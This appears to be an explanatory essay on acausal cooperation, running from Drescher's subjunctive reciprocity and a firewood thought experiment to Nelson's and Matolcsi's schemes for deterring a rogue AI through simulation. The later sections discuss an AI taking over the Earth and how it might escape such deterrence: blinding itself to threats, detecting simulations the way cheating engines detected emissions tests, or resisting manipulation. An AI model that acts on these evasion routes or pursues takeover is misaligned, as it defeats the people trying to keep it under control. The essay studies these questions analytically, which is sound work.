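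Now suppose that the shed is open. Ana has found Ben's bundle, burned it and slept well. Her choice in the morning is no longer evidence about Ben, because she knows what he did. A causal theorist and a plain evidentialist will both keep the hour. Drescher's advice to her is to cut the wood, for the same reasons as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem:

| Transparent boxes | The hut |
|---|---|
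| You can see the million | Ana has had her warm night |
| You could also take the $1,000 | Ana could also keep the hour |
| The predictor simulated you seeing a million | Ben faced the same decision after a warm night of his own |
| If you were to take both boxes, the large one would have been empty | If Ana were to keep the hour, Ben would have kept his, and the shed would have been empty |

The last row is as hard to accept for the hut as for the boxes, since Ana can see the ashes. It is arguably harder, because the predictor worked out what you in particular would do, while Ben never thought about Ana. The argument for the hut requires both the verdict on the transparent boxes and the claim that two people who solve the same problem are linked as closely as a chooser and a predictor. Someone who accepts only one of these will not spend the hour.

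The chain also has to start somewhere, and the first hiker finds an empty shed. If hikers cut wood only after finding some, nobody will ever start, and even if the custom did get going, the first interruption would end it. Suppose one hiker in twenty leaves without cutting any wood because of illness or a storm. A chain of hikers who cut only after finding wood will then last for 20 hikers on average. If everyone who can cut wood does so, whatever they found, 95 per cent of hikers have a warm night, and hikers average a little over $94 each, compared with $1 if nobody cuts any.

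The custom requires a hiker to get up after a cold night and cut wood for a stranger. She can't be acting for the sake of a benefit she has received, because she hasn't received one. Drescher's reasoning about the variant in which chance leaves the large box empty would apply to her. His verdict in that case is one of his least intuitive, but a custom needs it to recover from accidents.

### Acausal self-interest and the Golden Rule

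Drescher called the motive at work here acausal self-interest and contrasted it with the ordinary causal kind. Someone moved by causal self-interest asks, "What's in it for me?" Ana would answer that she gets an hour of work and no reward. Someone moved by acausal self-interest asks, "How would I like it if others treated me that way?" People usually ask this to arouse sympathy or a sense of fairness, but Drescher read it more literally. On his reading, Ana should ask it because, if she were to treat Carla that way, others would have treated Ana that way.

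Ana would therefore have this reason even if she did not care whether Carla freezes. Drescher described such choices as causing net harm to one's own interests and net benefit to someone else's, while being grounded in one's own goals. These descriptions are compatible because the harm includes only what the action causes. Clark describes the result as an ethics of "enlightened self-interest". The phrase normally refers to good conduct that brings causal rewards, such as reputation or returned favours. Such rewards would give Ana no reason to do anything when nobody is looking.

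In the talk, Drescher remarked that the conclusion was beginning to sound like the Golden Rule or Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. He acknowledged that many authors had noticed the resemblance in connection with the Prisoner's Dilemma. His own contribution was a reason for following such a rule. Clark points out that, unlike Kant, Drescher needs nothing beyond the physical universe and the goal-seeking machines in it, and concludes that Drescher has perhaps fully naturalised the principle. Drescher hoped that a reason of this kind would also help people decide whether and how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and what values to expect such machines to have.

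The resemblance to Kant is limited. Kant's imperative is supposed to bind people whatever they want, while Drescher's reason depends on wanting something that others can provide. A hiker who carries a good stove has no use for firewood, so she would lose nothing if she and everyone like her cut none. Kant would not excuse her for that reason. Drescher could reply that she needs other kinds of help, and that her decision whether to take a little trouble for a stranger is symmetric to other people's decisions whether to do the same for her. This reply works only if we may describe her decision that broadly, and his argument doesn't include a rule for choosing the description.

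### Who is in a similar position?

People can excuse almost anything by describing their situation narrowly enough. Suppose that Ana has a ferry to catch and tells herself that she is deciding only for hikers with ferries to catch. If that is one hiker in ten, there is a one in ten chance that Ben was among them, so on Drescher's reckoning cutting the wood is still worth $9.90 to her, far more than the hour. But if her excuse applies to only one hiker in 200, cutting the wood is worth about 50 cents, and she should keep the hour. With enough thought, anyone can find a feature that only one hiker in 200 shares. If every hiker acts on such a feature, nobody cuts any wood.

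Kant's ethics faces a version of this difficulty, since whether one could will everybody to follow a rule depends on how narrowly the rule is worded. Drescher has an answer that Kant lacked. If the link between Ana and Ben consists in how they reason, then what matters about Ana is that she is looking for a rare excuse, which a great many hikers could do. If she excused herself this way, Ben would have found an excuse of his own.

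Wei Dai thought Drescher's chapter on ethics had a fatal flaw because it overlooked an important difference between Newcomb's problem and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ. A predictor gains nothing by outwitting the chooser, whereas each prisoner would benefit from finding a way to defect that the other had missed. He suggested treating the decision to spend effort on that search as a defection, or as a defection with some probability. If this is right, competent players won't begin the search. But this requires some way to distinguish a search for excuses from an honest check on whether the other player is similar. Ana has to make that check, because the argument gives her no reason to cut the wood if Ben was nothing like her.

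Whether Drescher's argument applies to Ana depends on why Ben cut the wood. He may have done it out of habit, because he enjoys it, or because he felt sorry for the next person. In any of these cases, he would have cut it whatever Ana decided, so her warm night gives her no reason to do the same. Most everyday help probably comes from motives like these. The argument applies in proportion to the chance that Ben acted on reasoning like Ana's, and with these payoffs a chance of just over one in 99 is enough to justify cutting wood.

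That chance may be higher than it looks. Few hikers have heard of subjunctive relations, but many have asked themselves how they would like it if the shed were empty. If that question is a rough version of Drescher's reasoning, people who ask it and act on the answer are linked to each other even if they can't explain why. If the question only makes them sympathetic, they aren't. Drescher's examples don't show which is true, and asking the hikers might not reveal it either.

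Much less is required of the one who receives the help. Carla could be a fool, a small child or a lost dog, because Ana's reason concerns Ben and people like him. Hofstadter's argument gives a player no reason to cooperate with someone who can't follow it. Unlike most theories that start from self-interest, Drescher's broader form can give a helper a reason to help those who will never be able to reason or repay, provided that the helper's decision is symmetric to some more capable person's decision about the helper.

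### Free riders

Ana might ask why she shouldn't use the wood and leave without cutting more. In the transparent-boxes problem, Drescher could point out that people who would take both boxes never see the million, so their policy makes them poorer. He can't say this about the hut, because hikers who never cut wood still find some if the hiker before them cut it.

Suppose that 60 per cent of hikers always cut wood, that the rest never do, and that they arrive in random order. Those who cut wood get $99 × 0.6, or $59.40, on average. Those who never cut wood have the same chance of a warm night and keep the hour, worth $1, so they average $60.40. Free riders average one dollar more whatever the proportions. If the greater wealth of people who leave the $1,000 is an argument for leaving it, then the free riders' higher average is an argument for keeping the hour.

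Drescher's case has to rest on the other comparison, between what would happen if Ana cut the wood and what would happen if she didn't. If the 60 per cent all decide as she does, then had she kept the hour, they would have too, nobody would have cut any wood, and she would have got $1 instead of $59.40. The free riders get $60.40, but that is irrelevant because she can't join them while the people who reason as she does go on cutting wood. This is Hofstadter's reply about Jane and the concerts. It is coherent, but the facts about who ends up richer don't support it, whereas in the case of the transparent boxes such facts made the verdict persuasive to people who doubted the relation behind it.

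The hikers can't exclude free riders because they never learn who will come next. If they knew, subjunctive reciprocity would let them refuse to help free riders. Suppose Ana knows that Carla never cuts wood. Ana's decision not to help a known free rider is symmetric to other people's decisions not to help known free riders, and those decisions never hurt Ana because she isn't one. So she can refuse Carla without weakening her own claim on Ben. Gauthier's constrained maximisers follow much the same policy, but they must recognise each other before they can cooperate. Drescher's hikers can cooperate without recognising anyone, but as a result they also support free riders.

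### Correlation or reciprocity?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano later separated two reasons for cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that people often lump together. Correlation links your decision to the other player's decision, because the two share some structure. Reciprocity links your decision to the other player's *belief* about your decision, and it matters when the other player cooperates only with people it predicts will cooperate. Christiano compared reciprocity to an ordinary sale, in which I give you a toaster only because you would pay for it.

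Christiano's example is a game between two civilisations that see each other once through a wormhole. A player who cooperates takes a 1 per cent risk of dying, and a player who defects exposes the other to a 2 per cent risk. By the evidential formula, correlation alone justifies cooperating if the other player's probability of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher given that you cooperate than given that you defect. Drescher's payoffs require a difference of only about one point. Christiano thought the real difference was very hard to estimate, probably greater than zero but plausibly extremely small, since much of the correlation disappears once you have seen how other people play.

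Despite its name, subjunctive reciprocity is correlation on this classification. Each of Drescher's prisoners cooperates because both are solving the same problem, not on condition that the other will cooperate. Ben knows nothing about Ana and doesn't rely on a prediction of her behaviour. The predictor in Newcomb's problem does reciprocate in Christiano's sense, or comes close to it, because it fills the box only for people it predicts will leave the $1,000. So when Drescher moved from the boxes to the prisoners, he replaced a link that depends on prediction with one that depends on resemblance, but he treated both as the same "would be if" relation. Someone could accept the first link, because a predictor has worked through your decision, and doubt the second, because nobody has.

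A commenter doubted that Christiano's distinction between correlation and reciprocity was so clear. People might be kind by instinct because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for similar reasons, the commenter argued, and that instinct is in effect a prediction about others. Christiano answered that living among kind people doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to be kind. The pressure to be kind has to come from being kind to those one expects to be kind, which is already reciprocity. By this standard, a tradition of cutting wood for everyone who comes along still counts as correlation, however old it is.

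The distinction matters for acausal trade because a trade needs reciprocity. Drescher's agents instead give on the condition that the people in a position to help them make the same decision, which places no requirement on the recipient of the gift.

### A book that few people answered

According to the jacket of *Good and Real*, Drescher was an independent scholar with a doctorate in computer science from MIT who had recently been a visiting fellow at the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University. In a jacket quote, Dennett, who worked at that centre and had been one of the six cooperators among Hofstadter's friends, called the book a "breathtakingly original assault on all the Big Issues". He added that philosophers stuck in ruts often need a brilliant outsider.

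Wei Dai looked into the reception of Drescher's book some years after it appeared and found few reviews and almost no citations. He had been unable to make sense of the subjunctive relation himself, and it worried him that neither evidentialists nor causalists saw any need to rebut Drescher or comment on his ideas.

The reviews that did appear were friendly but unconvinced about the central relation. Clark disclosed that Drescher considered himself an ally of naturalism, which Clark's organisation promotes, and had spoken at its invitation the month before. The Bayesian Investor review described the book as an attempt to derive "ought" from "is" by way of Newcomb's problem. Clark thought the book's range, from quantum physics to consciousness and ethics, might make specialists suspicious, which may partly explain why there were not more reviews. A decision theorist would also have had to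 find the argument in the last third of a book mostly about other things.

*Good and Real* found its readers on LessWrong. Yudkowsky was not at all concerned by the silence of the academic camps. He saw Drescher's treatment of subjunctives as an attempt at partial progress rather than a well-defined theory, and guessed that Drescher might agree. After talking with Drescher at length, he also thought Drescher was trying to derive far too much "ought" from decision theory, including morality itself. He nonetheless called *Good and Real* the reductionist book "for now". Even on LessWrong, knowledge of the book was sometimes second-hand. One member put Hofstadter and Drescher on a list of authors he should "at least acquire a summary of".

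According to Wei Dai, Drescher came to regard the book's approach to decisions as inadequate and started looking again for the right one, which counts against the theory the book sketched. The lack of published criticism is very weak evidence for or against the argument, since hardly anyone who might have refuted it seems to have read it.

### Strangers with unequal means and strange tastes

Drescher showed how strangers could benefit one another without ever having contact with the people they hope will help them. Lewis's prisoners are in the same game as each other, as are Hofstadter's players, but Ana's benefactor and her beneficiary are different people, one in her past and one in her future, and neither has to know that she exists. In Oesterheld's later proposal for cooperation across a multiverse, an agent similarly helps some distant agents because it expects others who reason alike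 to help it. In Drescher's case the benefits still arrive through ordinary causes, since Ben physically left the wood in the shed, and only the connection from Ana's choice back to Ben's is not causal.

The terms are simple as long as everybody's position is the same. Suppose instead that half of the hikers are young and can cut a bundle at a cost of $1, while the other half are old and find the work so painful that it costs them $60. They arrive in random order, and the custom might take either of two forms:

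| Custom | Average gain to a young hiker | Average gain to an old hiker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cuts a bundle | $98 | $39 |
| Only the young cut a bundle | $48.50 | $49.50 |

Both customs are far better for everyone than an empty shed, but the young prefer the first and the old prefer the second. An old hiker who asks how she would like it if others in her position cut no wood will prefer that, since the young would still cut theirs. A young hiker who asks what he would like everybody to do will answer that everybody should cut wood. Both are following the Golden Rule, but they arrive at different customs. If the hikers could talk, they would settle on something, perhaps half a bundle from the old. Drescher had no counterpart to Gauthier's rule for fair bargains, and without one, people who reason equally well can expect different things of each other.

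He also assumed that people want much the same things. Ana knows that Carla would like firewood because Ana liked it herself. If the next guest were the bell-lover, firewood would be worthless to it, and Ana would waste the hour by treating it as she would wish to be treated. She would have to work out what it wanted and provide that, and expect a benefactor with different tastes to have done the same for her. Drescher's description of others' behaviour as "isomorphic" leaves room for this, since it means that the behaviour has the same structure, not that it must be the same act. But his players all wanted money, and his talk contained no case of different acts with the same structure. He also had no formal account of the "would be if" relation, so he could not check whether the link between two choices would hold between agents who differ so much.

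## Bargains with an agent that has different goals: proposals of 2007 and 2008

Drescher's players all wanted money, as Lewis's and Hofstadter's had. In 2007 and 2008, people worried about powerful AI began to consider partners with goals nothing like ours. Rolf Nelson, a contributor to SL4, a mailing list about AI far more capable than people, proposed a way to bargain with an AI that wants to consume the Earth. His scheme works by making the AI unsure whether it is real or simulated, and two philosophers had recently asked how such doubt should affect what one does. Yudkowsky put humanity in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a machine that cares only about paperclips.

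### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagined that Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never issues misleading messages, writes to him that it has made a duplicate of him, "Dup", in a replica of the base. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this letter. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

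The Force can't harm the real Dr. Evil. But Elga argued that once Dr. Evil has read the letter, he should think it equally likely that he is Dup, and that the risk of torture gives him a reason to surrender. Dup also remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, so Dr. Evil can't use that memory to work out which of the two he is, even if he was certain of his identity before the letter came.

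Elga's argument for exactly equal confidence uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate wake up in states that neither can tell apart. Elga made three claims about what Al should believe:

1. The probability of heads is 10 per cent, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
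2. It would still be 10 per cent if he learned that he was Al, because the researchers make the duplicate in either case.
3. It would still be 10 per cent if he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Only one set of probabilities fits all three claims:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% |
| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% |

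The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defended it by changing the story so that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes up then knows exactly what the third claim supposes, and Elga held that waking up tells him nothing about the coin. If he trusted his memory of being Al, he would have to be confident that the coin landed heads, even though heads had only one chance in ten and he would have the same memories after tails.

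Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objected that principles of this kind usually confuse uncertainty with risk. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argued that Elga's derivation is circular. These criticisms matter less for the threat than for the principle, because Dr. Evil only needs to think it likely enough that he is Dup, not assign it a probability of exactly one half. How likely is enough depends on how much he wants to avoid torture and how much he wants to destroy the Earth.

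His reason for surrendering is also an ordinary causal one. If he is Dup, surrendering will cause the Force to treat him well. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept this argument, unlike Hofstadter's or Drescher's.

### Bostrom: reasons to behave well at every level

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this kind of doubt to everybody. If advanced civilisations commonly run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, then most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we should think we probably are too. He argued that we can avoid this conclusion only if almost no civilisations become advanced enough to run such simulations, or almost none of those that do care to run them.

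Near the end of the paper, Bostrom considered how this might affect conduct. Simulators may themselves be simulated, so nobody at any level can be sure that they aren't simulated. Everyone has to allow that simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps by moral standards. Even the one civilisation that nobody is simulating would have a self-interested reason to behave well, because it can't know that it isn't simulated. Its having this reason strengthens everyone else's.

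The argument is speculative because it doesn't establish what the simulators want. They might reward kindness, but they might equally reward cruelty or whatever they find entertaining. Nelson's proposal deals with this by having people announce in advance what they would reward.

### Nelson's promise

Nelson described two possible futures. In one, somebody invents a friendly AI in 2040, meaning one that acts in humanity's interests, and all is well. In the other, somebody accidentally releases a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out the result of a certain calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computing equipment, which will kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson assumed that nothing anyone did in 2007 could make the good future more likely, and asked whether people could still do something to deter the rogue AI. His answer has these steps:

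1. In 2007, you make a public and credible promise about what you will do if the friendly AI is built.
2. You promise that in about 2050 you will ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have been built instead. The copy will have the goals, beliefs and observations that the rogue AI would have had.
3. The friendly AI will run the copy up to the point where it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity.
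4. If the copy attacks, you will switch it off and it will never finish C. If it becomes friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, you will let it finish.
5. In the other future, the real rogue AI has absorbed the internet and knows about your promise. It can't tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050, so it has a reason to spare humanity.

The promise protects people only in the future where the friendly AI does not exist, and requires a sacrifice only in the future where it does. Nelson made it before he knew of Elga's paper. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on his blog, he noted that Elga had described a similar approach with humans instead of AIs and had concluded that Dr. Evil should give in, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson guessed that Elga would not give in if someone threatened him this way.

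In an introduction for general readers, he admitted that neither he nor they would ever accept this line of reasoning, and that they would dismiss it as idiotic. People who read Bostrom's paper carry on living as before, but he was interested in the possibility that an AI might change its behavior.

### What the rogue AI should expect

Nelson worked out a more exact version with an AI that wants to maximise a reward. He set the value of taking over the world at 1 and the value of taking it over while leaving people reasonably free at 0.999. If it is a copy and takes over without regard for people, it gets nothing. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is a copy:

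| | It is real | It is a copy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes everything | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| It spares humanity | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The AI does better by sparing humanity whenever the probability that it is a copy is above 0.001. The threshold is so low because the AI loses almost nothing by letting people live, but loses everything if it attacks and is a copy.

Elga's principle doesn't determine that probability, because it applies only to duplicates in the same possible world. Elga expressly refused to extend it to duplicates in different worlds, since you would then have to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat. The real rogue AI and its copy belong to different possible futures, so the probability depends on how likely those futures are.

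Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that people build a friendly AI and an 80 per cent chance that they build a rogue one. There are 100 equally likely kinds of rogue AI, each aiming to carry out a different calculation, and the friendly AI picks one kind at random and simulates it once. Each kind has a probability of 0.8/100, or 0.008, of being built and 0.2/100, or 0.002, of being simulated. A rogue AI of that kind should therefore assign a probability of 0.002/(0.008 + 0.002), or 20 per cent, to being a simulation.

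One critic objected that nobody could promise to simulate every possible rogue AI, since they might want digits of pi, large prime numbers or any of the countless quantities that individual mathematicians care about. A defender replied that simulating a random sample is enough. Because the number of kinds of rogue AI cancels out, the reply is correct, provided that the friendly AI has a fair idea of which kinds were likely. If it picks from 10,000 kinds because it can't tell which 100 were likely, the probability falls to about 0.25 per cent, which is still enough with Nelson's payoffs. If it picks from a million, the probability falls to 0.0025 per cent, and the rogue AI should attack.

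Nelson's own calculation used AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. AIXI halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the computer program needed to express it. The hypotheses "I am real" and "I am a copy" describe nearly the same world, but they need different instructions for finding the agent within it, such as "find the first powerful AI ever to exist" and "find the second". If the instruction for finding the copy is more than about ten bits longer, the AI gives itself a probability below 0.001 of being a copy, and the promise fails.

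In the same draft, Nelson set a puzzle. Alice and Bb each offer to build a friendly AI. One of them will succeed and the other will build AIXI by mistake, but nobody can tell which is which, so they toss a coin to choose the builder. This seems to give a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome. Suppose Alice is the one who would succeed, and she credibly announces that her AI will simulate the AIXI that Bob would have built. If Bob wins the toss, his AIXI will suspect that Alice won and that it is only a simulation, and may leave people alone. Nelson thought this could raise the chance of some kind of friendly outcome to nearly 100 per cent.

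### A promise nobody has written yet

Nelson's second proposal leaves the details to the friendly AI. You promise that if things go well, you will ask it which promise you should have made in 2007 to give a potential rogue AI the best reason to become friendly, and then act as though you had made that promise. He later called this the Open Promise and limited it to about 0.00001 of humanity's resources. In return, it should raise humanity's expected gains by at least the same proportion, for example by lowering the chance of extinction from 50 per cent to less than 49.9995 per cent. People also don't have to do anything they consider plainly unethical, such as inflicting pain on simulated beings.

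This version of the proposal no longer relies on one party hearing a threat from another. The rogue AI has to work out which promise a friendly AI would choose, and the friendly AI has to work out which promise would have persuaded the rogue AI, so each has to model the other. In his draft on AIXI, Nelson suggested that it might be enough to program the friendly AI to use superrationality to maximise its own prior probability of existing.

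### From a threat to mutual cooperation

"norman noman" and other contributors to the SL4 thread reworked the idea. In their version, a rogue AI in one possible world cooperates with a friendly AI in another, and presumably a great many other AIs of both kinds do the same, all simulating one another. Nobody has the advantage of moving first, and nobody deters anybody else.

The friendly AI has resources that the rogue AI would value highly, and the rogue AI can spare or kill the humans the friendly AI cares about. The friendly AI simulates the rogue AI to see whether it spares people and, if it does, devotes some resources to the rogue AI's goal. Before sparing anyone, the rogue AI can likewise simulate a friendly AI to check that it would do this. Each gives up something it values little for something it values much more, as the bell-lover and the statue-lover do. Unlike them, the two AIs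 could never meet even in principle, because at most one of their worlds is actual, unless something like Everett's branching universe is true.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) says Nelson's post is the first mention of the idea he knows of, and proposes a version that specifies the rewards. In his version, if people build an AI that shares their values and later settle much of the universe, they should simulate many worlds in which a young AI takes over. They should give ten real planets to a simulated AI that leaves people alive on Earth, and at best a server to run on to one that doesn't.

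Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and values each planet equally. By sparing the Earth, it loses one planet if the Earth is real and gains ten if the Earth is simulated. It should therefore spare the Earth if the probability that the Earth is simulated is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. At the 20 per cent worked out above, it loses an average of 0.8 planets and gains an average of 2 by sparing the Earth.

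Matolcsi says this is basically the same as acausal trade. The arithmetic is the same, but the bargain can be read in two ways, which require the AI to accept different things. On the first reading, the AI doesn't know whether it is real, and it spares the Earth because doing so may cause its simulators to reward it. On the second, the AI knows it is real, and it gives up a planet in its own world because, if it does, people in another world will have given it ten in theirs. The second reading requires no deception and no doubt about what is real, as one of Nelson's later critics pointed out. It requires only a credible partner and an AI that cares about what happens in other worlds. But a causal decision theorist will accept only the first reading, since sparing the Earth in one world can't cause a reward in another.

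### Could the AI refuse to listen?

One objection is that the rogue AI could become the first mover by altering its own program, before it first looks at the outside world, so that it can't understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would see that commitment and have no reason to make the threat.

Whether this works depends on what the simulators do with an AI that has blinded itself. Let b be its chance of finishing its calculation if it takes the Earth, g its chance if it spares the Earth, and s the probability that it is a copy. If the simulators switch off every copy that attacks, blinded or not, a blinded AI succeeds with probability b × (1 − s) and an AI that listens succeeds with probability g. Blinding itself is better than listening only if b × (1 − s) is greater than g. But in that case the AI would do better to attack without blinding itself, so the trick gains nothing against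 these simulators.

The simulators may not keep simulating an AI that blinds itself, however, because simulating an AI that is sure to ignore them uses resources and can't save anyone. If the rogue AI expects them to reason this way, it can solve its problem by blinding itself. If they expect it to blind itself only for that reason, they should keep simulating it anyway. Ordinary bargainers settle such contests by committing first and making sure the other side knows. Agents in different possible worlds can't do that, and no fact about which of them committed first will settle the matter.

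Nelson listed several other ways in which an AI might be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considered simulations. Its builders might give it an axiom that its world is real, because they believe that theirs is. It might create many simulated copies of itself, presumably to outnumber those of its opponents. It might have a rule against letting anyone manipulate it through rewards or punishments, even when giving in would serve its other goals. He thought the chance of success was small but not negligible, and that the attempt might be worthwhile given what was at stake.

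Nelson's version differs from the later one on the last of those possibilities, because an AI with a policy of ignoring threats might still accept an offer. Matolcsi doesn't count his scheme as a threat, since the simulated AI is no worse off for having been created and gets a safe retirement even if it refuses. Elga's torturers were plainly making a threat. Nelson's promise falls between the two, because the copy would not exist without the promise but would be switched off before finishing the only thing it wants to do.

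### Goals that a simulation can't satisfy

Nelson's rogue AI can achieve its goal inside a simulation, because a simulated calculation is still a real calculation, and it wants nothing more once it has 400 decimal places. An AI that wants paperclips may not count simulated ones. It would then conclude that it should take the Earth, since that is the better choice if it is real and nothing it does matters if it is simulated. Nelson's defenders accepted this and limited his original scheme to AIs with goals that they can complete. Offering the AI real planets removes this restriction but means giving up more.

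Another critic said he would answer any such threat with "Bring on the torture!" He reasoned that if he were the real person, the threat was empty, and if he were a simulation, he would gladly suffer for the sake of the version whose success matters. This reasoning is coherent for someone whose goal concerns only the real world. It doesn't help Nelson's AI, because neither the original nor the copy cares which world the calculation takes place in.

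The scheme also requires the real AI to be unsure whether it is in a simulation. One critic suggested that an AI might learn to recognise simulations, much as some car makers' engines recognised emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. Defenders answered that a simulation need not be as detailed as reality, since a simulated AI has never seen reality and doesn't know what level of detail to expect. That may fool a simulated AI, but a real AI that finds its world too intricate for anyone to have simulated will no longer be in doubt. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to commit itself early, before it is clever enough to find out whether it is simulated.

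### Who would pay, and why

*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson's revised list, gives more attention to the simulators. A useful simulation might take too many resources. The simulated AI might escape and cause the disaster that the builders had avoided. A future society might have ethical rules against creating intelligent beings for this purpose. People might also not want to honour an old promise, or might keep it only in some trivial way.

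The AI researcher Nate Soares later raised a different doubt, reported by Matolcsi, about whether the survivors would have enough to trade. He argued that being 20 per cent confident that people will succeed is not the same as thinking that they succeed in 20 per cent of future branches. The outcome may already be nearly settled, and we may not know which way. If success needed 75 coin-flips of quantum luck, it would happen in about one branch in 38 billion trillion, and the survivors could hardly get back a single star for the losers even by giving up everything they had. Matolcsi replies that he doesn't believe the chances are nearly that small, and that one can count branches from 200 years ago instead of from today.

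The rogue AI's confidence in the promise matters far more for some goals than for others. In the example with 100 kinds, if the AI believes that people will keep their promise only one time in four, the probability that it is a copy falls from 20 to about 6 per cent. That is still 60 times the probability that Nelson's AI needs, but too low for the AI that wants paperclips and would get ten planets.

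Why, then, would people keep the promise at all? By 2050, in the world where all went well, they know that they are safe. Simulating a rogue AI would use resources and bring them no benefit, because what the rogue AI does in another world does not affect theirs. They are in the position of Hume's second farmer after the first has helped him, or of Ana in the hut with Ben's firewood already burned. They may keep the promise because they value promises, or because they care about the people in worlds where things went badly. Otherwise, they need a reason like Drescher's. This is especially clear with the Open Promise, which asks them to act on a promise they never made. Nelson's argument gives the rogue AI a causal reason to do its part, but gives the friendly side none.

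### Yudkowsky on winning

In January 2008, Yudkowsky published *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a post in favour of taking one box. In his version, the predictor, Omega, has been right on all 100 occasions so far. To the usual complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality, Yudkowsky replied that Omega would be unfair if it paid only people who list their options in English and choose the last one alphabetically, but it pays everyone it predicts will take one box, however they reason. He argued that rational people shouldn't find themselves envying the mere choices of others, and that if one-boxers keep getting rich, one should look for a way of reasoning that leads to taking one box.

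Drescher had made a similar point about the rigged exam. In Yudkowsky's version, a theory of rational choice has something wrong with it if it reliably leaves its followers poorer than people who choose differently. This test is easy to apply to Newcomb's problem, because the people who choose differently have had the same opportunity. It is much harder to apply to an exchange where free riders end up richest, as with the hikers' firewood.

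### Lives against paperclips

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (September 2008), Yudkowsky objected that the usual story is not really a Prisoner's Dilemma for most people, because it asks them to pretend to be perfectly selfish and they aren't. For example, if you value your partner's points at three-quarters of your own, then with the usual payoffs mutual cooperation is worth 5.25 to you (3 + 2.25), while exploiting your partner is worth only 5. If your partner defects, cooperating is worth 3.75 to you and defecting 1.75. Cooperating is better in both cases, so there is no dilemma. People who feel that cooperating must be right may therefore only be noticing that they care about the other player.

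Yudkowsky therefore replaced the partner. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. The only way to make the substance is to work with a machine from another dimension that wants to turn it into paperclips. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again. Each has one chance to seize more of the substance for itself, which destroys some of it. The outcomes are:

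| | The machine cooperates | The machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

The machine feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips and no hurt if people betray it, so people have no reason to feel sorry for it. If the machine is going to cooperate, defecting saves another billion people and loses two paperclips. Defecting then looks right as well as tempting, and cooperating out of kindness to the machine would be misplaced. The machine cares as little about human lives as people do about paperclips, so it sees the game in the same way. Yet if both defect, a billion people die whom mutual cooperation would have saved. Yudkowsky asked readers who had prided themselves on cooperating what they would do in this case.

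Any reason to cooperate has to come from a link between the two choices. By the evidential formula, with lives valued equally, cooperating is better if the two sides are more than 75 per cent likely to make the same choice. At 90 per cent, cooperating saves 1.8 billion people on average and defecting saves 1.2 billion. But the story includes no reason for a machine that makes paperclips to choose as people do. Since the two sides want different things, the likeness would have to be in how they decide. One commenter on the post pointed readers to the chapter of *Good and Real* in which Drescher defends cooperating in such games on the basis of subjunctive reciprocity.

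"The same choice" is easy to define in Yudkowsky's table, because each side has the same two options and the payoffs match: 3, 2, 1 and 0 paperclips for the machine, and the same numbers in billions of lives for people. He also specified that the machine cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so people can't offer to make some in theirs or threaten to destroy any. This rules out the kind of exchange that the SL4 thread had arrived at, in which each side promotes the other's goal in a place the other can't reach. The two sides also have contact, though brief, because they draw on one supply.

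### Trading across possible worlds

In Nelson's thread and Yudkowsky's puzzle, the two sides have different goals, unlike in almost all the earlier cases. In the thread, they also give each other different things. One spares people, the other makes paperclips or finishes a calculation, and each does so only because the other would do its part. They can have no contact, since they exist in different possible worlds. No earlier proposal had combined all these features.

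The terms of the bargain were not settled in the thread, however. In Matolcsi's version, a paperclip-making AI that saw a 20 per cent probability of being simulated would spare the Earth in exchange for anything more than four planets, and people with billions of planets might be willing to give up thousands. Nelson left the choice of terms to the friendly AI but did not say how a rogue AI in another world would know what the friendly AI had chosen.

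The main gap in these proposals is the reason to keep the bargain. Nelson relied on an AI that can't tell whether it is simulated. That uncertainty gives it a motive that any causal decision theorist would recognise, but the motive disappears once the AI finds out. An AI that knows it is real needs another reason to keep its side, and so do the people who have already survived. Yudkowsky thought there was such a reason, at least for Newcomb's problem, but he didn't set out a theory that implied it in either of his posts.
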